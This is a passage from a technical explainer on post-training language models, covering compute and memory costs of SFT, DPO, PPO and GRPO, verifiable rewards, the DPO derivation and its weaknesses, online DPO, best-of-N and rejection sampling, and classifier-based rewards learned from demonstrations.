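Privacy can matter more than price. A hospital that can't send out patient records can't get comparisons from the usual human or model sources, but, as Sun and van der Schaar point out, it can still use its doctors' diagnoses and prescriptions as demonstrations. A company could do the same with conversations between customers and its best support staff. Both organisations would already have these records from their normal work, so the writing costs them nothing extra.

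The hospital could still collect comparisons, but they would lose much of their price advantage. It could pay its own doctors their hourly rate to make them, or run a judge model on its own computers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates that a self-hosted model costs at most about a quarter of a cent per example, not counting the staff needed to set it up. The hospital would still need some doctors' judgments to check how well the model judges medical answers.

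Existing records also need work before they become good demonstrations. A prescription records what a doctor decided but often not why, and notes written for colleagues may be poor examples of how to answer patients. Some of the recorded decisions will also have been wrong. Training inside the hospital doesn't remove every privacy risk, since a model can memorise details from the records and reveal them later. Sun and van der Schaar tested their methods on Anthropic's public dialogue data, so their experiments don't show how well private records would work.

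## Compute, memory and engineering at each stage

SFT uses much the same software as pretraining, while reinforcement learning has to run several networks at once and generate its own training text.

### Compute at each stage

A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at $10^{15}$ operations per second. According to Ouyang and colleagues, pretraining the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Reinforcement learning therefore used about 12 times as much compute as SFT. It used 1.6% as much as pretraining, and SFT used 0.13% as much.

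These figures leave out reward model training, failed runs and the search for good settings. The 60 petaflop/s-days also include training on the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in, which may account for most of the total. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The pretraining text contained about two million examples, and if each filled GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, training on them took about 51 petaflop/s-days. The same assumption gives 5.1 for SFT, close to the reported 4.9, so the assumption is probably not far off. Reinforcement learning itself would then have used about 9, roughly twice as much as SFT.

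Newer models show no standard ratio. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI and gives the time and number of graphics processors (GPUs) for most stages of the 32-billion-parameter version. Smaller projects report similar details for two Cantonese reasoning models (*CantoneseLLM v2*, 2026), a reasoning model for Indian languages (*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, 2026) and a 4-billion-parameter model that writes code for educational animations (*ManimCode*, 2026).

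| Model | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Ratio of RL to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175B | 4.9 petaflop/s-days | 60 petaflop/s-days | 12 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | 9,216 GPU-hours for one run | 112,896 GPU-hours for the final 21 days | 12 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, both sizes | 327 GPU-hours, including continued pretraining and preference training | 1,697 GPU-hours | More than 5 |
| *ManimCode*, 4B | 128 GPU-hours | 21 GPU-hours, without the reward model's machine | 0.17 |
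| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | About 17,205 GPU-hours | 763 GPU-hours | 0.04 |

Much of the variation comes from how long developers run reinforcement learning. The last two models in the table were trained for 40 steps, while Olmo 3.1 was trained for 2,300 and was still improving when Ettinger and colleagues ran short of compute. The final 21 days of that run used about 11% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. At the $2 per GPU-hour the researchers assume, those days cost about $226,000, and one SFT run cost about $18,000.

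Not every run works the first time, so the real totals are higher. Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT at four learning rates side by side, which quadrupled the compute it used. They also lost at least one of the first five days of reinforcement learning to unstable hardware or software. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, failed attempts added 775 GPU-hours, or 46%, to the compute used for reinforcement learning.

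### A memory budget for 7 billion parameters

A network in training takes up much more memory than one that only produces outputs. With the common Adam optimiser and mixed precision, each trained parameter needs 16 bytes:

- 2 for the parameter itself
- 2 for its gradient, the slope that determines the next update
- 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps

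A frozen parameter needs only the first 2 bytes. A 7-billion-parameter network therefore takes 112 GB when trained and 14 GB when frozen.

| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 140 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 252 GB |

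SFT therefore needs at least two 80 GB GPUs, and PPO needs at least four. The table assumes that all the networks are the same size and that the software splits them across GPUs without keeping duplicates.

It also leaves out activations (the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients) and the memory needed for generation. While generating text, a model caches results for every token so far. In the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each would need about 34 GB. Many newer models have a smaller cache. If generation runs in separate software, that software usually needs its own 14 GB copy of the policy.

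The rule of 16 and 2 bytes agrees fairly well with a real example. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report that a saved copy of their 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 TB with the optimiser's data and 132 GB without it. That is about 17 bytes per parameter and just under 2. (The match isn't exact in principle, since saved copies usually omit gradients and optimisers differ in what they store.)

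Zeng and colleagues also estimate that DPO needs less memory than RLHF for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarises Reddit posts in batches of two. By the rule above, a model of that size would need 18 GB for DPO and 36 GB for PPO, before activations. Zeng and colleagues' figures are also estimates, not independent measurements. They attribute the saving to DPO keeping only the policy in memory, which is true if the developer computes the reference model's probabilities in advance and stores them. Doing so would reduce DPO's memory use in the table to 112 GB.

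Using smaller reward and value models greatly reduces the memory PPO needs. By this rule, SFT of InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy needed about 2,800 GB. PPO with 6-billion-parameter reward and value models needed about 3,260 GB, only 16% more. If all four networks had 175 billion parameters, PPO would have needed 6,300 GB.

Adapters save even more memory. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to its layers. If these have 1% as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter network, SFT needs about 15 GB instead of 112 GB. The reference model needs no extra memory, because switching off the adapter restores the original network. *ManimCode* used adapters for both SFT and reinforcement learning, on the same four GPUs. It ran the reward model on a separate machine because that model had 27 billion parameters, nearly seven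 times as many as the policy.

### Why generation takes so long

SFT can process all the tokens of a demonstration at once because the text already exists. A policy must generate an answer one token at a time, and for every token the GPU must read the whole model from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so each token takes at least 4 milliseconds and an answer of 16,384 tokens takes more than a minute. Generating many answers in a batch lets them share each read, but the batch is not complete until the longest answer is.

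In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 81% of a typical step for the 8-billion-parameter model (373 of 462 seconds) and 87% for the 30-billion-parameter model (770 of 889 seconds). The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time. In a short earlier stage, however, updating the policy took the most time for the 30-billion-parameter model.

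Developers usually generate responses with specialised software, such as vLLM or SGLang, and train with a different program. The two can share GPUs, which suits small projects. *CodeTS* (2026), for example, trains a model to write programs that produce time series. It runs the policy, reference model and generation engine on the same two GPUs. To leave room for everything else, it limits the generation engine to 45% of the memory and keeps batches small.

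Larger projects often run generation and training on separate GPUs, so that neither has to wait for the other. The trainer must then send every new version of the policy to all the generation engines. For a 70-billion-parameter model, each transfer is about 130 GB. Xu and colleagues found that their two main bottlenecks were these transfers and loading saved models from shared storage. For the transfers, they had to adapt a faster program to their supercomputer's network.

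Working in parallel also means some answers come from an old version of the policy, so developers limit how old that version can be. In one set of experiments, Xu and colleagues accepted answers from at most two versions back. They also noticed that the first training batch contained the answers that finished fastest and the second contained the slowest, which made early measurements of reward and length misleading.

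### Settings to tune

Reinforcement learning also has the most settings to tune. The values below for SFT, DPO and GRPO come from *WildTrace*, which trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The reward model values come from InstructGPT.

| Stage | Main settings | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Learning rate, epochs, maximum length, mixture of data | 0.00008; two epochs; 32,000 tokens |
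| Reward model | Learning rate, epochs, model size, grouping of pairs | One epoch; 6 billion parameters; all pairs from a prompt together |
| DPO | Learning rate, penalty weight β, number of comparisons | 0.000001; β of 5; one epoch |
| GRPO | Learning rate, answers per prompt, sampling temperature, clipping range, updates per batch, KL weight, number of steps | 0.000001; 8 answers; temperature 1.0; clipping at 0.2 below and 0.272 above; 4 updates; 450 steps |

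PPO adds the value model's learning rate and the λ used in estimating advantages.

Ettinger and colleagues say they needed several experiments to find good settings for each new base model, because the theory of post-training, and especially of reinforcement learning, is less developed. SFT also took some trial and error, and their final SFT model is a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates. They also had to tune the size of the DPO dataset, because they found that training on too many comparisons could hurt.

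Settings that work for one model may fail for another. Xu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO, in which the policy generates new answers during training and a judge model picks the best and worst. At 70 billion parameters, the same approach gave short, brittle answers until they added a round of ordinary DPO before it.

### Apertus 1.5, stage by stage

A group led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus 1.5 in October 2026. The model accepts text, images and speech, and is one of the newest with fully open data and training code.

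| Stage | Examples | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.7 million text examples, plus images and speech | 159 billion tokens | 155 billion tokens |
| SFT with long inputs | 9.5 million (8B) or 12.2 million (70B) | 35 billion tokens | 45 billion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 349,300 prompts | 480 steps, about 1 million answers | 180 steps |
| Ordinary DPO | 245,898 comparisons | Not used | One epoch |
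| Online DPO | 242,688 prompts | 12 answers per prompt; under 12 hours on 96 GPUs | 8 answers per prompt; under 12 hours on 576 GPUs |
| Training on a published charter of values | 8,354 prompts | 2 hours on 128 GPUs | Not used |

The second stage repairs damage from the first, in which SFT on shorter sequences lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of finding information in 262,144-token inputs from 54.8 to 8.3. In the last stage, a judge model comments on how well an answer follows the charter, and the policy learns to answer as it would if it had seen the comments.

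Xu and colleagues don't include post-training in their energy estimate, but their other figures allow a rough comparison. At the speeds they measured in pretraining, SFT for the 8-billion-parameter model would have taken between 8,000 and 13,000 GPU-hours. Online DPO took at most 1,152 and the charter stage 256. The SFT figure is high because of the images. Text made up only 7.8% of the SFT tokens, so SFT on the same text alone might have needed 600 to 1,000 GPU-hours, about as much as online DPO.

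Other models handled much of the data preparation for these stages. For ordinary DPO, 24 models with up to 675 billion parameters wrote the answers, and a 235-billion-parameter judge scored them. To decide which mathematics prompts needed worked reasoning in the SFT data, Xu and colleagues trained an extra 8-billion-parameter model and sampled eight answers to each prompt. They included the reasoning only for prompts where all eight answers failed.

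More stages also leave more room for mistakes. Xu and colleagues left the charter stage out of the 70-billion-parameter release because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. They later traced the problem to inconsistent tokenizer settings between that stage and the one before it.

### Automatic checks in place of a reward model

Apertus 1.5 used verifiable rewards in its reinforcement learning stage, instead of a reward model like InstructGPT's. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this method as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based check. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a known solution. For code, it runs tests and gives a reward only if the answer passes all of them. For instructions such as a word limit, it checks whether the answer complies.

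The reward rules can be very simple. Zeng and colleagues describe one reproduction of DeepSeek's R1 that gave 1 point for the right format and −1 for the wrong one. A correct answer earned 2 more points, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2.

Checks like these need little compute. In the first reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, computing rewards took about 11 seconds in total over 150 steps. Replacing the reward model also reduces GRPO's memory use from 140 to 126 GB in the earlier example. Without a KL penalty, GRPO doesn't need the reference model either, and its memory use falls to 112 GB, the same as SFT. Some checks still require a lot of engineering. Xu and colleagues ran code tests on a separate cluster and dropped prompts that required outside tools because the tool servers couldn't keep up.

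Right-or-wrong rewards can waste generated answers. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so a group that is all right or all wrong provides no training signal. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of eight-answer groups will be all correct. Ettinger and colleagues discard groups of either kind and keep sampling until the batch is full. Rule-based checkers can also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, so in some experiments Xu and colleagues had a judge model review the rejected answers.

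A program cannot check some qualities of a response, such as whether an explanation of the Moon landing suits a six-year-old. According to Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek found that optimising only for rule-based rewards produced a model that mixed languages, so it added SFT and preference training. Olmo 3 uses reinforcement learning with both automatic checks and, for general chat, scores from a judge model. Apertus 1.5 uses automatic checks for reinforcement learning and DPO for open-ended quality.

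Automatic checks and a judge model can help with the same task. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus scored 80.2 after SFT. Starting from that SFT model, reinforcement learning with automatic checks raised the score to 85.8, and online DPO with a judge model raised it to 86.1. Using reinforcement learning and then online DPO raised it to 89.6.

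## Methods that keep comparisons but drop a stage

Automatic checks can replace a reward model only on tasks where a program can verify that an answer is good. For other tasks, developers still rely on comparisons, but they don't have to run every stage of RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Best-of-*N* selection and rejection sampling keep the reward model but skip reinforcement learning.

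### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best possible policy for stage three's KL-penalised objective:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ stands for the sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute.

RLHF goes from a reward to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues go the other way. They take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

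$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term measures how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. The second is still intractable, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the second term cancels:

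$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Now put the policy in training in place of $\pi^\star$, and write $h_\theta(x, y)$ for an answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss then gives the DPO loss:

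$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \big[h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The DPO loss requires only the probabilities that two networks give to two existing texts. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in the form DPO uses after adding a constant for each prompt. These constants change neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so the change of variables does not restrict which preferences the method can represent.

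### One pair at a penalty weight of 0.1

Suppose an annotator prefers the answer about the astronauts and their rocks to the one about the Saturn V. Relative to the reference model, training has raised the log-probability of the first answer by 2 and lowered that of the second by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in reward is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first answer is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. Before training, the model matched the reference model, so the predicted probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

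A log-ratio of 2 means the whole answer is 7.4 times as probable as before. In a 200-token answer, this requires an average increase in probability of only about 1% per token.

The next update raises the first answer's log-probability and lowers the second's, each with a weight of $\beta(1 - 0.62) = 0.038$. This weight shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. The weighting seems to matter, because Rafailov and colleagues found that training without it could make the model degenerate.

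A drawback of the loss is that it depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 therefore also give 0.47, although the preferred answer is now only 37% as probable as it was. Lambert describes this as a common pattern, called preference displacement, in which both answers' probabilities fall and the rejected answer's falls further. The lost probability goes to other answers, about which the comparison contains no information.

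### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO needs no reward model, no value model and no generation during training. Each step resembles SFT on two texts, with a frozen reference model for comparison.

It still needs comparisons, and it usually starts from an SFT model. When Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for a dialogue task, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred answers first. (Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, uses a similar loss without comparisons, by treating demonstrations as the winners and the model's own answers as the losers.)

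DPO's results can depend heavily on the model it starts from. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on comparisons about safety. After SFT on a general instruction dataset and then DPO, the model answered safely 55.4% of the time. Extra fine-tuning on safe answers from the comparison data, before DPO, raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra step. Removing comparisons in which both answers were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe, brought DPO to 95.8%, but the second filter made the model much less helpful.

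### An answer the data never mentions

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO has a more basic weakness, which they illustrate with three possible answers and a single comparison. To apply this to the Moon landing, suppose the reference model gives the astronaut answer half the time, the Saturn V answer the other half, and never a list of unrelated questions. The annotator prefers the astronaut answer.

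| | Astronauts | Saturn V | List of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy from RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If *a* and *b* are the policy's probabilities for the first two answers, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. It reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$, no matter how small *a* is. A policy that gives the list 90% of the time can therefore minimize the loss. RLHF can't produce this policy, because the reference model never gives the list.

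The proof relies on that exact zero, but real language models give every answer a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference model gave the list 1% of the time and split the rest evenly. With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF would also arrive at 0.1, 0 and 0.9 if the reward model scored the list about 0.61 above the astronaut answer, and a single comparison of the other two answers would not rule out such a score. So the more practical difference is in training. If the policy starts to write lists, RLHF scores and penalises them in stage three, whereas DPO never evaluates them.

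Xu and colleagues saw this in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, where one answer missing from the comparisons rose in probability from 0.11 to 0.23 under DPO, while PPO kept such answers rare. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a practical case in which DPO models trained with a low penalty weight broke the required output format, but GRPO kept to it 100% of the time, even with no KL penalty. However, GRPO's reward directly penalized each format error, which gave it an advantage.

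### DPO against PPO

The first results favoured DPO. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%. But the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and for dialogue the only PPO model they tried, which came from another group, did no better than its untuned base model, so they used best-of-128 selection as a rough stand-in for PPO.

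Xu and colleagues suspected that PPO had been poorly tuned. They improved it with much larger batches, rescaled advantages and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. On introductory programming problems, PPO with a batch size of 64 and none of these changes lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%, while PPO with all three raised it to 44.4%.

They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data and used GPT-4 to compare the two methods' answers with each other. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and 28% were ties. This is a moderate lead on one dataset with one small model. The lead was much smaller when GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, where PPO won 57% and DPO 55%. GPT-4 also has biases, and Rafailov and colleagues found that with a simple prompt it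 favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did.

Their results on competitive programming look more dramatic, but they are weak evidence about learning from human preferences. DPO solved none of the test problems, while the SFT model solved 15.2% and PPO solved 22.4%. The DPO model was writing meaningless code, so something had clearly gone wrong in training, and PPO learned from real test results instead of human preferences.

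Later work mostly finds that reinforcement learning performs slightly better but takes far more resources to train. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Ivison and colleagues in which better comparison data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. It also reports that training with PPO takes four to eight times the resources of training with DPO. Lambert likewise places DPO "a hair behind" and considers the data far more important than the algorithm.

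Model size may change which method scores best. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics problems. At 0.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below the best methods that don't generate answers during training, and used 46 times as much compute. At 1.5 billion, it scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT and about 49.8% for DPO. A larger model solves more problems, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce. The methods' scores differed by up to 19.3 points on the mathematics test, but by less than half a point on general reasoning tests.

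Attempts to improve DPO have had mixed results. One of the best-known variants, SimPO, averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens and drops the reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends it as the default. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and found that only SimPO differed significantly from the original, performing worse. At 7 billion, however, SimPO was the most accurate of the offline methods. A new variant in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) beat DPO by 0.55 points on one chat benchmark and 3.7 on another.

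Noisy labels are another concern. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says practitioners typically restrict DPO to clean comparisons and already aligned models. DPO is still common, however. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred open models, describes training with DPO on more than 200,000 comparisons and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that used it.

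### Online DPO

Ordinary DPO can only work well on behaviour that the starting model and the comparisons already cover, as *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) points out. Online DPO extends the coverage during training by repeating three steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more answers to a prompt.
2. A judge picks a better and a worse one.
3. The policy takes a DPO step on that pair.

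If the policy drifts towards producing lists of unrelated questions, those lists now appear among the answers being compared, and they lose. People can't label pairs as fast as training produces them, so a model normally does the labelling. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version by Guo and colleagues that prompts a language model to choose between two answers.

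Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how up to date the model that generates the training answers needs to be. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct and trained separate models for chat and mathematics. For chat, a reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers before training. In a semi-online version, the model that generates answers received the latest parameters every 10 steps, and in the online version it received them at every step.

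| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended chat, and the AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length. The gap between offline and online DPO must come mainly from using the current policy's answers. It can't come from better judgments, because all the trained models used the same source of rewards. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less.

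These results cover only one starting model. The reward model also gave higher scores to long answers, and answers generally got longer during the online chat runs. Lanchantin and colleagues allowed for this bias when choosing checkpoints but didn't remove it from training.

A preference model can help even when it is trained only on the original comparisons. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that DPO with repeated rounds of new answers beat offline DPO when both started from the same data, and suggests that an explicit preference model explains part of the gap. This fits the view of Liu, Shi and Sun that a separate reward model can be the better choice when data is scarce, while DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent people's preferences well.

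Online DPO brings back answer generation during training, along with a reward model or other judge, but still avoids PPO's value model. It saves less computation over GRPO, mainly by updating on two answers per prompt instead of a whole group. Semi-online training recovers some speed because many answers can be generated in parallel between updates. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that the method remains limited by the answers the policy generates.

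### Best-of-N selection and rejection sampling

A developer with a reward model can use it without changing the policy. In best-of-*N* selection, the policy writes *N* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In the reward model's ranking of the policy's answers, the best of 4 random answers falls on average at the 80th percentile, the best of 16 at the 94th, and the best of 128 at the 99th. Each further gain therefore requires many more answers.

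Best-of-*N* sampling avoids the instability of reinforcement learning, but the model must generate *N* answers to every question. Rafailov and colleagues consider that impractical even for moderate *N*. In their dialogue experiment, the benefit of generating more answers levelled off at about 128, and DPO did about as well with one. Lambert notes that related techniques now appear in expensive "Pro" versions of chatbots, whose users pay for the extra computation.

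In rejection sampling, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks the best. The prompts often come from the SFT stage. The developer then fine-tunes the policy on the selected answers with the ordinary SFT loss, using them as demonstrations that the model itself wrote. According to Lambert, successful projects have generated 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, usually at a sampling temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. Llama 2's chat models and Anthropic's early assistant were both trained this way, though few teams have documented the details.

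A method can keep either the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the top five overall selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Ranking answers across prompts is risky with a reward model trained on comparisons, because its scores for different prompts need not share a zero point. A prompt could be left out of the training data only because its scores have a lower zero point.

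Lambert also suggests fine-tuning another copy on randomly chosen answers as a control. If the model trained on the selected answers does no better than this copy, the reward model has added nothing.

Rejection sampling discards bad answers, while DPO and reinforcement learning use them to teach the policy what to avoid. In the mathematics experiments of *GroupDPO* (2026), methods that compared groups of good and bad answers beat both rejection sampling and DPO on single pairs. The advantage over single pairs is less certain because Lanchantin and colleagues tried a similar grouping and saw no substantial change.

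### What each method needs

The table assumes that training starts from an SFT model and that any reward model learned from human comparisons.

| Method | Data beyond the SFT demonstrations | Networks | Answers to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | None | Policy | None |
| PPO | Comparisons, prompts | Policy, value model, reference model, reward model | At least one per prompt, throughout training |
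| RLOO or GRPO | Comparisons, prompts | Policy, reference model, reward model | Several per prompt, throughout training |
| DPO | Comparisons | Policy, reference model | None during training |
| Online DPO | Comparisons, prompts | Policy, reference model, reward model or other judge | At least two per prompt, throughout training |
| Rejection sampling | Comparisons, prompts | Policy, reward model | Often 10 to 30 or more per prompt, before fine-tuning |
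| Best-of-*N* | Comparisons | Policy (unchanged), reward model | *N* for every question a user asks |

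## Inferring a reward from demonstrations in one pass

Best-of-*N* selection needs a policy and a reward model. Sun and van der Schaar train the reward model on demonstrations alone, without comparisons. They observe that SFT is only one way to make a model's answers resemble an expert's, and that measuring the resemblance in the other direction leads to a reward.

### Two ways to match an expert

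Let $\pi_E(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the expert writes answer *y* to prompt *x*. The KL divergence from expert to policy, which Sun and van der Schaar call forward, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[\log \pi_E(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term depends only on the expert, so training can't change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the average SFT loss. Minimising the SFT loss therefore minimises the forward KL divergence. The reverse divergence swaps the two distributions:

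$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_E(y \mid x)\big]$$

If the model can copy the expert exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same policy. The choice matters more when it can't. Suppose experts explain the Moon landing either as a story or as a list of facts, and almost never as a muddle of the two. A small model can't produce two separate peaks, and has to settle for one of these policies:

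| | Story | Muddle | List of facts | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | | |
| Broad policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow policy | 96% | 3% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the broad policy, even though a third of its answers are muddled. Reverse KL favours the narrow policy, which nearly always produces the story and almost never the list. These tendencies are usually called mass-covering and mode-seeking, respectively.

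The narrow policy is better for someone who asks one question and wants one good answer. Breadth is also useful, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) credits it with letting models generate valid text that isn't in their training data.

The distinction is less clean than it looks in the table. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that reverse KL can move probability onto a subset of the likely answers within a few training steps, even when the model could represent all of them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the two labels are too simple for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In that setting, the target depends on the reward, the reference model and the strength of the penalty, and when the penalty is weak, either direction of KL can produce a concentrated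 target.

### From a classifier to a reward

Forward KL is convenient because it requires only samples from the expert and probabilities from the model. Reverse KL requires the expert's probability of writing the model's outputs, which is unknown when the expert is, for example, a human contractor.

One alternative is to search for the reward whose best policy would make the demonstrations most probable. Zeng and colleagues describe this approach and note that its main limitation is assuming a complete list of the available choices. For a language model, that list would have to include every possible answer.

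Sun and van der Schaar borrow a trick from earlier work on imitation learning. They train a classifier *D* on a mixture of expert answers and model answers, half of each, to output the probability that a given answer came from the expert. The ideal classifier outputs

$$D^\star(x, y) = \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_E(y \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

If the expert is four times as likely as the model to write an answer, four out of five copies in the mixture are the expert's and the output is 0.8. The reward is

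$$r(x, y) = \log D(x, y) - \log\big(1 - D(x, y)\big)$$

For $D = 0.8$, the reward is $\log 4 = 1.39$. An answer equally likely to have come from either source gets 0, and one with $D = 0.2$ gets −1.39. With the ideal classifier, the reward equals $\log (\pi_E / \pi_\theta)$. Its average over the policy's own answers is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so raising the average reward brings the policy closer to the expert.

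This is easy to implement. A classifier normally computes a raw score and passes it through the function $\sigma$, and that raw score is the reward. The network can therefore be the same as an ordinary reward model, trained with a different loss. The Bradley–Terry loss applies $\sigma$ to the difference between two answers' scores, while the classifier's loss applies it to each score separately, so a score of zero has a meaning that it lacks in a reward model trained on comparisons.

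Matching the expert under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, gives the reward $-\log(1 - D)$ instead, and Wiliński and colleagues use $\log D$. All of these rewards rise with *D*, so best-of-*N* selection picks the same answer with any of them. The choice can matter in reinforcement learning. When *D* goes from 0.8 to 0.99, Sun and van der Schaar's reward rises by 3.2, but $\log D$ rises by only 0.2, so a policy trained on $\log D$ gains little from making an already convincing answer more convincing.

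The ratio holds only for the policy that generated the classifier's training examples, so the classifier is out of date once the policy changes. The standard solution is to alternate between training the policy and training the classifier. Sun and van der Schaar reject this as unstable and resource-intensive for language models, and train the classifier only once.

### When the classifier learns style

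Training a reward model once to distinguish expert demonstrations from the untrained model's outputs works badly. The expert is usually a person or a stronger model, and differs from the model being trained in many ways unrelated to quality. Suppose every demonstration about the Moon landing calls the reader "you" and uses short paragraphs, while the untrained model rarely does either. A classifier could separate the two sources almost perfectly from those habits without learning whether three astronauts flew or four. It would be useless as a reward model, because a policy trained on it would just learn to write short paragraphs.

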